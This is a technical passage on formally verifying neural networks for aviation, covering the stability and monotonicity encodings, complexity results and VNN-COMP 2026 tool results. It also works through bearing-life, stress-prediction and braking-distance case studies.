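The first and third constraints force *y* to be 0 when *a* = 0, and the second and fourth force *y* to equal *z* when *a* = 1. The solver can then find the exact minimum of 2·(*v* + *m*) − 3*y*, which is 2.2. This is a mixed-integer encoding, because some variables are continuous and others are whole numbers. If *a* may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the values of *y* between the ReLU and the straight line used in linear relaxation. Solvers use this easier problem to rule out cases without examining each one.

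### Monotonicity: two copies or one slope

The example network is not monotone in speed. At a mass of 0.5, its output falls from 2.6 at *v* = 0.8 to 2.4 at *v* = 1. To find such a violation or rule it out, a tool can encode two copies of the network that share the same mass and look for values that satisfy all of these conditions:

- 0 ≤ *v* ≤ *v′* ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ *m* ≤ 1
- *y* = *f*(*v*, *m*) and *y′* = *f*(*v′*, *m*)
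- *y′* < *y*

One solution is a mass of 0.5 with speeds of 0.8 and 1. If there were no solutions, the network would be monotone in speed over the whole domain. The tool can also maximise *y* − *y′* to find the largest fall, which is 0.2. The network would therefore meet a requirement with a tolerance of 0.2.

Interval bounds are of little use for comparing two copies of the network. For speeds up to 0.8, where the network is monotone, they put both *y* and *y′* between 0 and 3.6, so they do not rule out *y′* being lower than *y*. Splitting the input range does not help, because whenever *v* and *v′* lie in the same small range, both outputs have the same bounds and *y′* could still be slightly lower. The tool has to track the relation *v′* = *v* + *h*, where *h* is non-negative. The difference between the outputs is then 2*h*, which is never negative. PyRAT's developers say it can handle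 properties that involve several inputs or networks because it tracks such relations.

The tool can instead bound the slope of a single copy of the network. The first unit contributes 2 to the slope in *v* and is always on, except at the corner where both inputs are 0. The second contributes −3 when it is on. The slope therefore lies between −1 and 2 over the whole domain, which is inconclusive because the range includes both signs. When the tool splits the domain at *v* = 0.8, it finds a slope of 2 below that speed and −1 above it. This proves monotonicity up to 0.8, and any two different speeds above 0.8 are a counterexample.

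A network can be monotone even when the calculated lower bound on its slope is negative. For instance, the network 2·ReLU(*v* − 0.5) − ReLU(*v* − 0.8) has slopes of 0, 2 and 1, so its output never falls as the speed *v* rises. An interval calculation over the whole range gives a lower bound of −1 because it includes the case where the second unit is on and the first is off, which would require a speed both above 0.8 and below 0.5. Splitting the range at 0.5 and bounding the slope on each part removes this false alarm.

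Slope bounds can also prove stability. The example network's slope is never steeper than 2 in either input, so errors of 0.1 in both inputs can change the output by at most 0.4. This holds at every point of the domain, while the earlier proof covered only the neighbourhood of one point. In deep networks the slope bounds become looser from layer to layer, so the method is rarely this effective without splitting.

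Until recently, users could not express the two-copy question directly in VNN-LIB, the language in which most tools read properties. Its first version allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that users had to merge the two copies into one larger network file. The tool then could not share bounds between the copies, and the file it verified was not the one that would run in service. In the new version, users can declare a second network "equal-to" the first, or "isomorphic-to" it if the two share only their structure.

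A VNN-LIB query must describe a counterexample to the requirement. To check monotonicity, an engineer asks for a pair of inputs whose outputs satisfy *y′* < *y*. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such pair exists, so the requirement holds. An engineer who entered *y′* ≥ *y* by mistake would be asking whether at least one pair behaves correctly, which is true of almost any network.

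### How the cost grows

Proof time depends mainly on how many units are undecided, meaning on for some inputs in the region and off for others. In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases to check. A smaller input region usually has fewer undecided units, so a local property is easier to prove than a global one.

How hard a property is to prove depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark turns a network into one that computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but some cases still end without an answer. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed another of the benchmarks, trained six image classifiers with such a method and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 stability properties.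 With a limit of 1,000 seconds each, about 5% ended without an answer. A certifier cannot count those cases as passes. The developers can allow more time, retrain the network, or look for other evidence for the unproved region.

Theory suggests that no tool will avoid the problem entirely. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as is certifying robustness. For a problem in co-NP, a "no" answer always has short evidence, in this case a pair of inputs, but a "yes" answer may not. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would also solve every other problem in co-NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

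The proof builds a network *g* from a logical formula. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, *g* outputs 0 everywhere; otherwise, it outputs 1 for at least one input. Wurm then adds an input *t* between 0 and 1 and forms the network ReLU(*g*(*z*) − *t*), where *z* stands for the original inputs. If *g* is 0 everywhere, the new network also outputs 0 everywhere, so it is monotone (non-decreasing) in *t*. If *g*(*z*) is 1 for some *z*, the output falls from 1 to 0 as *t* rises from 0 to 1, so the network is not monotone. A fast monotonicity checker could therefore quickly decide whether such a formula can be satisfied, which is known to be a hard problem.

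The result assumes fixed rational weights, exact arithmetic and an operating domain defined by linear inequalities. Wurm notes that the result was already known for ReLU networks from research on rules extracted from them, and contributes a construction that uses only ReLU units. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not predict how long verifying a particular braking-distance network will take. Hard cases also extend beyond a few finely tuned sets of weights. Wurm cites work by Soltanalian showing that small random changes to the weights do not make exact verification easy on average, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

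Problems of equal complexity can also differ in running time. A two-copy encoding has twice as many units as a single network. If 20 units are undecided in a single network, there are up to about a million cases to check, but if 40 are undecided across the two copies, there are up to about a trillion. This is a good reason to try a slope bound before the two-copy encoding.

The problem tends to get harder when the assumptions don't hold. For networks with S-shaped activations, Wurm shows that checking monotonicity belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder than co-NP. The same is true of safety checks that allow the stored weights to vary, for example because radiation has flipped a bit in memory. Wurm considers architectures with built-in monotonicity a reasonable response to this difficulty.

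### What the tools could do in 2026

The yearly competition is the best public evidence of what verification tools can do. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, received nothing for failing to answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

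α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 and settled 94% of the tasks. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, was close behind with 2,279 points and 92%. Its developers used an AI coding assistant to create it in two months. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth, each with just under 80% of the tasks.

SuperSimple settled 46%, which gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Simple methods therefore find most of the violations, but most of the proofs need more advanced methods.

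The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16), convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100), residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
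| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. The tool proved every property of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the tasks for the small transformers unanswered. However, some of the VGG16 tasks change only a single pixel, whereas the designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks removed tasks that simple methods could prove. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely a tool is to succeed on a typical network of each kind.

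ACAS Xu is the closest comparison for a component with a few physical inputs. Its networks have 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Some of the verification tasks on these networks originally took days, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. Seven tools also settled every task in Collins Aerospace's benchmark on remaining life. These results are encouraging for small surrogate models, but *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026), a review of 46 studies, lists limited real-world validation and poor scaling to large models among the persistent gaps.

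Two new benchmarks are based on ACAS Xu. The first tests monotonicity by comparing two runs of a network. Four tools refuted all 50 of its properties and a fifth refuted 47, which shows that these tools can find violations, but not that they can prove there are none. The second compares two networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four, while PyRAT proved 40 and refuted none. The competition report describes neither set of properties, so it is hard to judge how demanding they were.

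NN4Sys, a benchmark with networks for databases and video streaming, provides better evidence that tools can prove monotonicity. Some of its tasks require that a larger input produce a larger output, and the tool α,β-CROWN proved all 194 tasks. However, the published totals do not separate the monotonicity tasks from those that limit the prediction error.

### Wrong answers and disputed proofs

The organisers seldom know the right answer to a task in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the organisers can confirm it, they mark the opposing proofs as wrong. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, every claimed proof gets full points, even if the property is false.

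SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes and returns "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider. SobolBox reported 204 proofs in the main track, and the organisers marked only two of its results as incorrect, but that low error count does not prove the remaining claims.

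Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200 transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may use a much better method for transformers, but it finished tenth overall and had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The benchmark's designers removed most tasks with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Without further evidence, a certifier should not rely on the extra 77 proofs.

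Even strong tools make mistakes. On the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for five other tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT. These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof is much more serious for certification, because anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it.

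An applicant can reduce the risk by having a second, independently developed tool check each proof. Benchmarks with known answers also help. One in the competition consists of 100 logical formulas translated into networks, half of which have a counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, an applicant has to justify trusting the tool itself, which falls under tool qualification.

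Rounding causes another kind of disagreement. In the worked example, the lowest output is exactly 2.2. If the requirement permitted a change of 0.4, the lower limit would also be 2.2 and the property would hold in exact arithmetic, but a computer that rounded the output to 2.1999999 would report a violation. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results rose from 0 to 19 for one tool and from 2 to 20 for another.

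In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted counterexample in the same software environment and required its inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still received points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. This prevents the tolerance from causing a true property to be judged false. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer rounds.

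Many tools treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the installed software rounds at every step, so their proofs may not hold for that software. The first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to specify the arithmetic. According to Roy and colleagues, the new version requires a number type, such as 64-bit floating point, for every input and output. Declaring the type makes the question precise, but the tool must still account for rounding in its proof. PyRAT's developers claim that its calculations do this on an ordinary processor, but they do not make the same claim for the graphics processors that speed up large analyses.

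## Checking around test points: a bearing-life estimator

Collins Aerospace trained a neural network to estimate how much longer an aircraft bearing can stay in service, then used verification tools to check whether the estimates are stable and monotone. The engineers checked the network only around the recorded examples in a test dataset, not over its whole operating domain.

The work was part of a joint project between Collins and EASA, and they published the results in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, or ForMuLA. The report does not recommend specific methods or tools, according to EASA's summary page, *IPC Project ForMuLA*. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, by Kirov, Rollini, Di Guglielmo and Cofer, presented the verification method later that year. Collins had an interest in a positive result. The project's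 goals, as listed in slides Cofer presented in May 2023, included proposing formal methods as a means of compliance and positioning the company as a technology leader.

### The estimator

In preventive maintenance, mechanics service a bearing on a schedule, whatever its condition. With an estimate of its remaining life, an airline could inspect, lubricate or replace each bearing when it needs it. In ForMuLA, the estimate is used only for maintenance on the ground, where a mechanic can inspect the bearing if the value looks doubtful. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a benchmark description in which Collins also describes a possible use in flight, to inform pilots about the health of components. Pilots could not inspect the bearing, so an in-flight version would need stronger evidence.

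The input to the network is a time window of condition indicators such as vibration. The network is convolutional, so its first layers slide small sets of weights, called filters, along the window. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the first of three successive readings from the third. It outputs 2 for the readings 2, 3, 4 and 0 for the readings 4, 4, 4, so later layers can distinguish a climbing signal from a steady one. Collins released three versions with different numbers of filters and input sizes, and with between 5,500 and 28,000 units, all using ReLU activations. Collins trained all three on the same recordings of components wearing out during flight.

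### The requirements as local checks

For stability, a local check starts from a recorded window *w* and lets some of its readings vary. With the disturbance as a percentage *p* of each reading, one can write it as:

if |*w′*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ| ≤ *p* · |*w*ᵢ| for every *i* in *S*, and *w′*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ for all other readings, then |*f*(*w′*) − *f*(*w*)| ≤ δ

Here *S* is the set of readings that may be wrong. The requirement exists because sensor noise should not change a maintenance plan. If δ is 30 hours and the network estimates 300 hours for the recorded window, its estimate must stay between 270 and 330 hours for every permitted disturbance.

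In the public version of the case, *p* ranges from 5% to 40% and *S* contains 2 to 16 readings. The choice of *S* matters as much as the percentage, because a proof for one set does not cover the others, and a window with 200 readings has more than 10²³ sets of 16. A proof that lets all 200 readings vary at once would cover every set, but it is harder to obtain and more likely to fail.

The monotonicity requirement concerns the trend of an indicator within the window. Wear does not reverse itself, so a bearing whose vibration is climbing should not get a longer life estimate than the same bearing with steady vibration. As an illustration, an engineer could add a shift *s*ₜ to each reading and require:

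if *w′*ₜ = *w*ₜ + *s*ₜ, with 0 ≤ *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ … ≤ *s*ₙ, then *f*(*w′*) ≤ *f*(*w*)

Adding shifts of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 to the steady readings 2, 2, 2 gives the increasing readings 2, 2.2, 2.4. No reading falls and the trend becomes steeper, so the pointwise and trend forms of monotonicity both require here that the estimate not rise. The public properties use shifts of 5% to 20%.

The public version also includes "if-then" properties, which do not depend on a test point. They require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. Wider input ranges make these properties more difficult, because the estimate could fall outside the expected range for more inputs.

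When checked locally, all these requirements involve a single copy of the network. Kirov and colleagues encode them as linear constraints, which existing tools accept.

### Bounds first, then simulation

Kirov and colleagues combine two methods. The first, abstract interpretation, calculates bounds on the network's output, and interval bounds are the simplest kind. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the team uses simulation-based falsification, which means running the network on individual inputs to search for a violation.

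The table shows three possible outcomes for windows with an estimate of 300 hours and a permitted range of 270 to 330 hours. The figures are illustrative.

| Window | Calculated bounds (hours) | Range found by simulation (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 to 325 | not needed | Proved |
| B | 255 to 340 | 262 to 321 | Refuted |
| C | 255 to 340 | 275 to 322 | Open |

For window C, the true minimum lies between 255 and 275 hours. Tighter bounds might prove the property and more simulation might refute it, but neither is certain to settle the question. Using both settles more cases than using bounds alone, because bounds that are too loose cannot show whether a violation exists. It also takes less computation than splitting every inconclusive case until the tool reaches an answer. Kirov and colleagues conclude that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable, while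 EASA's summary says that the tools still need to scale better.

### What the test points can support

Reducing the global requirement to local ones is the most important and least secure step in the argument. The requirement applies to every window in the operating domain, but the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of recorded windows.

Those neighbourhoods cover a tiny part of the domain. If a box extends 5% of the range on either side of each reading, it covers at most a tenth of that reading's range. With 20 readings, it covers at most 10⁻²⁰ of the domain, and a million such boxes cover at most 10⁻¹⁴. But this figure is too pessimistic, because most of the domain consists of windows that no bearing would produce, such as vibration that jumps from one extreme to the other at every step.

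The result is more fairly read as a statistical claim about locally proved properties. If 1,000 windows drawn independently from service conditions all pass a local stability check, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of windows in service would fail it. This helps a maintenance planner because it limits how often ordinary sensor noise could change an estimate by more than the permitted amount. But it is not a global proof, and it depends on a test dataset that represents service conditions. The ForMuLA project also used statistical methods to assess the quality of its data, and the local checks rely on that assessment.

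Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, the turbine study from 2023, uses 100 consecutive windows of 30 time steps each in its larger tests. If a window advances one step at a time, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 steps, so the 100 windows are much weaker evidence than 100 unrelated ones. The same is true of windows from a bearing recorded from new to failure. If the 1,000 windows came from only 20 bearings, it would be safer to count bearings. If no window from those 20 bearings failed the test, we could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of bearings would have a window that fails.

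The windows that matter most may also be rare. If only ten of the 1,000 come from the last 50 hours of a bearing's life and all ten pass, the failure rate in that period could still be up to 26%, even though the rate over all windows must be below 0.3%. Developers can correct this by selecting more test windows from worn bearings and reporting their results separately.

Local monotonicity checks can also miss violations between test points, as they did for the toy network. For bearings, this is most likely where wear progressed quickly. If the recorded vibration jumps from about 2 to about 4, upward shifts of 20% from the lower value reach only 2.4. An engineer could find such gaps by checking the distances between neighbouring test points, then add artificial windows there. It would be better still to also prove monotonicity for the ranges between test points.

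Kirov and colleagues left the evidence for the reduction to future work. The ForMuLA results went into MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning that EASA had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists the project's three use cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection during maintenance. None estimates remaining life from a time window, so MLEAP was not an obvious place to test the reduction on bearings.

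### The public benchmark, 2022 to 2026

Collins submitted its three networks to the yearly verification competition in 2022. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the public materials, which include the trained models, test datasets, example properties and procedures for generating more properties. A script with an adjustable random seed picks test points and generates stability and monotonicity properties around them. Anyone with a verification tool can repeat this kind of check, which is unusual for an industrial aviation case.

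Six tools attempted the benchmark in 2022.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalised results |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 16 | 45 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| PeregriNN | 14 | 42 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 1 | 42 | 15 |

The tools refuted almost three times as many properties as they proved. This ratio does not measure how often the estimator failed its certification requirements, because the designers deliberately varied the size of the disturbances, up to 40%, and did not derive them from a particular sensor. The totals also combine stability, monotonicity and if-then properties, so they do not show which requirement the networks violated most often.

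α,β-CROWN received its penalty because it had not saved the counterexample for a real violation. The penalties for CGDTest, a testing tool that searches for violations by gradient descent, are more instructive. It found nearly as many violations as the other tools, but Müller and colleagues report that across the competition it often marked a property as holding when other tools had found a counterexample. A developer who treated every failed search as a proof could make the same mistake, so the two-step method has to leave such cases open.

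Most of the tasks were quick. nnenum, MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN each earned the bonus for the fastest answer on at least 56 tasks. Under the rules, times below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, so the three tools must have tied on most tasks, probably at about a second or less. The networks have up to 28,000 units, but disturbing only a few readings leaves most units fixed on or off throughout the region.

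The benchmark kept the same design in the competitions from 2023 to 2026 (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2022 the four best tools had already settled between 59 and 61 tasks each, so the benchmark hardly distinguished between them. EASA's 2023 concern about scalability therefore applies less to local checks on networks of this kind.

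However, a new estimator might be harder to verify, and better tools do not make the test dataset more representative. If each local check takes about a second, a manufacturer could check two properties at each of 10,000 test points in under six hours. The main uncertainty would then be whether those points are representative.

### A stress predictor with 216 inputs

Airbus faced a similar problem with a surrogate model for structural maintenance. Maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have similar flight histories, and plan for the worst case. An airline could save money by calculating the stress in each aircraft's parts from the loads it has actually experienced, but the physical simulations are too slow for routine use. The surrogate, mentioned earlier, is a network with two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each that predicts 81 stress values from 216 inputs. Ducoffe,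 Povéda and colleagues (2024) checked its local stability at 1,000 test points in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was then developing for use.

Before Airbus had formal tools, its engineers sampled random disturbances around each test point. With 216 inputs, random sampling can badly underestimate the worst case. Suppose all the inputs affect a stress value equally and each can be wrong by up to 5%. The worst case occurs when all 216 errors push the stress in the same direction. In a random sample, most of the errors cancel, and the typical change is only about 4% of the worst case. A million samples would be very unlikely to produce a change half as large as the worst case.

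The requirement lets every input vary by 5% of its value at the same time. The permitted change in each output depends on the size of the original prediction:

if |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ 10, then |*f*ᵢ(*x′*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ 1

if |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| > 10, then |*f*ᵢ(*x′*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ 0.05 · |*f*ᵢ(*x*)|

Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie" after the shape of the permitted region. The fixed limit near zero forms the knot, but it does not meet the limit outside it. A prediction of 10 may change by 1, while a prediction of 10.1 may change by only about 0.5, and the limit does not return to 1 until the prediction reaches 20. Using the larger of the two limits would remove this step. The networks almost never violated the limit in the knot, perhaps partly because it is twice as large as the limit just outside.

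The verification has three stages. A gradient-based search first looks for a violation in each of the 81 outputs, and a single violation fails the test point. Linear relaxation then tries to prove that the remaining points have no violations, and an exact mixed-integer solver handles any that are still undecided. The Collins method lacks this third stage, which can settle every remaining test point if the solver has enough time.

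The table gives the results for two of the five networks, which differ in their number of training epochs (passes through the data).

| Stage | Network trained for 2 epochs | Network trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for violations | 442 of 1,000 points refuted in 10.7 s | 448 of 1,000 points refuted in 11.5 s |
| Linear relaxation | 554 of 558 points proved in 2.0 s | 529 of 552 points proved in 1.9 s |
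| Exact solver | 4 of 4 points proved in 3.9 s | 23 of 23 points proved in 307 s |
| All three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Using the faster methods first made the whole check 16 times faster for the first network and about three times faster for the second. For the second network, 23 difficult points accounted for 96% of the running time. The checks ran on a single Apple M2 Pro processor, and no point reached the solver's 300-second limit.

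The exact solver, used alone, also refuted 442 and 448 points, so the simple search had missed no unstable point. This is encouraging for methods that end with a search, but the Collins benchmark shows that a search does not always find every unstable point. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may require more advanced searches, because violations will be rarer and harder to find.

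More training did not improve stability. The network trained for 500 epochs failed at slightly more points than the one trained for two. The training objective rewards accuracy at the examples but does not penalise steep changes between them, so the paper recommends adding stability to it.

### What a failure rate of 45% means

The failure rate is high partly because a test point fails if any one of its 81 outputs does. If each output failed independently at only 0.74% of the points, about 45% of the points would still fail. In the Airbus networks, some outputs were much more vulnerable than others, so the engineers can concentrate on those or reconsider whether the system needs them.

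Even a perfect model could fail this requirement. In a structure that responds linearly, the stress is a weighted sum of the loads, and some loads counteract others. Suppose one load contributes +100 to a stress value and another contributes −80, for a total of 20. If the first is 5% higher and the second 5% smaller in magnitude, the contributions become +105 and −76, and the stress rises to 29. The change of 9 is physically correct, but the limit for a stress of 20 is 1. An error of 5% in every input changes the sum by at most 5% only when all the loads push in the same direction.

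Some of the violations may therefore come from an overly strict requirement rather than a fault in the network. Ducoffe and colleagues say that structural experts helped choose the values, but they also call for investigating looser limits. Engineers could check by applying the same disturbances to the physical simulation at a few of the failed points. They should correct the requirement if the simulated stress changes as much as the network's prediction, and correct the network if the simulated stress changes much less.

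The input tolerance needs similar care because the network receives normalised loads. If the normalisation subtracts an average, 5% of the normalised value is not 5% of the load. For example, with an average of 100 and a scale of 20, a load of 110 becomes 0.5. A 5% tolerance on 0.5 is 0.025, which lets the load vary by only 0.5, whereas 5% of the load itself is 5.5. A load exactly at the average would have no tolerance at all. The engineer should set the tolerance in physical units and then convert it.

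There is also no reason for the input and output percentages to be equal. The output limit should be based on how much error the maintenance plan can tolerate. If fatigue life falls with the fourth power of stress, a part under 5% more stress than predicted has a life about 18% shorter than planned. A plan with only a 10% margin in fatigue life could tolerate underestimating stress by about 2.7%, so the Airbus output limit would be too loose for that plan, even though it may be too strict for the assumed load errors.

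Like Kirov and colleagues, Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks a finite number of points and does not prove stability over a continuous domain. They drew the test points to match the distribution of the training data, so the failure rate is a reasonable estimate for similar loads, with a sampling error of about three percentage points. The estimate does not cover unusual manoeuvres that are missing from the training data. Airbus has since released the three-stage pipeline as open-source software called Airobas. Its worked examples include a runway braking distance estimator.

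## Checking the whole operating range: a braking-distance network

Researchers from Airbus and IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, checked a braking-distance network over its whole operating domain instead of around test points. They found that the network violated a monotonicity requirement in a small part of the domain, and they calculated the size and location of that part. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) presents the method. Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), gives a full account, and Ducoffe and colleagues returned to the case in 2024.

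### The brakes and the requirement

The network is a surrogate for a physical braking model that is too slow to run on board. It is small, with 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 ReLU units. Two of the inputs are continuous and 13 are discrete, ten of which describe the aircraft's four brakes.

Each brake is in one of five modes, from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. Vidot took this order from an expert on the system. One brake state is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. The predicted distance must never fall when the brakes get worse and the other inputs stay the same.

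Suppose a brake degrades during a landing and the predicted braking distance drops from 1,400 m to 1,300 m. The crew, or a runway-overrun warning system, would calculate that the aircraft has more runway to spare just when it has lost braking force.

Most of the brake inputs have no required direction. For each mode, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the left-right difference. One more altered brake is a deterioration if that brake was normal before, but an improvement if it was in emergency mode. Only the numbers of normal and released brakes have a fixed direction, because normal is the best mode and released is the worst. Even these numbers cannot change alone. For example, when a normal brake becomes altered, four inputs change at once. Checking the sign of a slope would therefore not work here, so the method compares pairs of brake states.

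The inputs do not distinguish between the two brakes on the same side, so each side has 15 possible states and the aircraft has 225. In 10,800 of the 25,200 possible pairs of aircraft states, one state is better than the other. The requirement does not apply to the other pairs, such as one altered brake on the left compared with one on the right.

The other five inputs are equal within each pair, so the analysis does not test whether the prediction rises with a continuous input such as speed. Vidot leaves that extension to future work.

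### Dividing the domain and classifying the cells

The algorithm works on cells. A cell combines a pair of brake states with a range of values for the other inputs.

1. Start with one cell for each of the 10,800 pairs, covering all values of the other inputs.
2. For each cell, encode two copies of the network as a mixed-integer problem and ask the solver for a violation, meaning a case where the worse state has the shorter predicted distance. If there is none, the requirement holds throughout the cell.
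3. If there is a violation, ask the solver for a case that satisfies the requirement. If there is none, the requirement fails throughout the cell. If there is one, the cell is mixed.
4. Divide the mixed cells into smaller ones and repeat steps 2 and 3 for those.

After each round, the cells that fail throughout give a lower bound on the share of the domain where monotonicity fails. Adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. Vidot and colleagues call the true share the Non-Monotonic Space Coverage.

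Vidot illustrates this with a simplified network that should never predict a shorter braking distance on a wet runway than on a dry one. Each cell is a square in the speed-weight plane.

| Round | Cells in the full grid | New cells that fail throughout | Mixed cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 81.25% | 93.75% |

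In round 3, the solver examines only the four quarters of the cell that was mixed in round 2. The bounds can only get closer together, because no later round changes the result for a cell that holds or fails throughout.

An assessor should check two details of any implementation. The solver looks only for drops above a small threshold, so that equal predictions don't count as violations. "Holds" therefore means that no drop exceeds the threshold, and the assessor needs to know its value. The solver can also run out of time, and Vidot's pseudocode has no separate branch for this. A programmer who followed it literally would record a timeout in step 2 as proof that the requirement holds, but cells with a timeout should be grouped with the mixed ones.

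### Between 1.39% and 1.61%

Vidot ran five rounds on the real network.

| Round | What the cells divide | Cells in the full grid | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake states | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | Also the other three discrete inputs | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | Also the two continuous inputs | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | The same, more finely | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
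| 5 | The same, more finely still | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

In the first round, the solver proved the requirement for 88% of the pairs, for all values of the other inputs. Later rounds returned only to mixed cells, so the solver examined roughly 940,000 cells in total, less than 1% of the final grid. The analysis took under ten hours on a laptop.

In the last two rounds, the gap between the bounds fell from 0.83 to 0.43 and then to 0.22 percentage points. The mixed cells lie along the boundary of the failing region. With two continuous inputs, that boundary is a line, so halving the cell width doubles the number of mixed cells and halves their total area. With six continuous inputs, each halving would multiply the number of mixed cells by about 32. The result is encouraging for small networks whose inputs are mostly discrete, but not for networks with many continuous inputs.

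A developer who only wants to prove monotonicity can check far fewer pairs, just the 600 in which a single brake gets worse by one mode. Every larger deterioration is a series of such steps, so if no single step shortens the predicted distance, a larger deterioration can't shorten it either. Counting only these 600 pairs would probably give a different failure percentage for the same network, so the percentage means little unless the applicant states which pairs it covers.

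### What the percentage measures

The 1.5% is a share of comparisons, not of inputs. Each brake state appears in 96 of the 10,800 comparisons on average, and the state with four normal brakes appears in 224. If the network greatly overestimated the distance for that one state, errors at only 0.4% of the inputs could make up to 2.1% of the comparisons fail. The violations could also be scattered so widely that every input is involved in at least one.

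The percentage is not the probability of meeting a violation in service either. It gives equal weight to every pair of brake states and to every interval of the continuous inputs, whereas most real landings have four normal brakes. To estimate that probability, engineers first have to define the event. A sensible definition is that the brakes get worse during a landing and the predicted distance falls as a result. The table illustrates this definition, assuming landings are spread evenly over the other inputs.

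| Deterioration | Share of all comparisons | Part of these that fails | Probability per landing | Probability of a violation per landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four normal brakes becomes altered | 0.02% | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Any other | 99.98% | 1.5% | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

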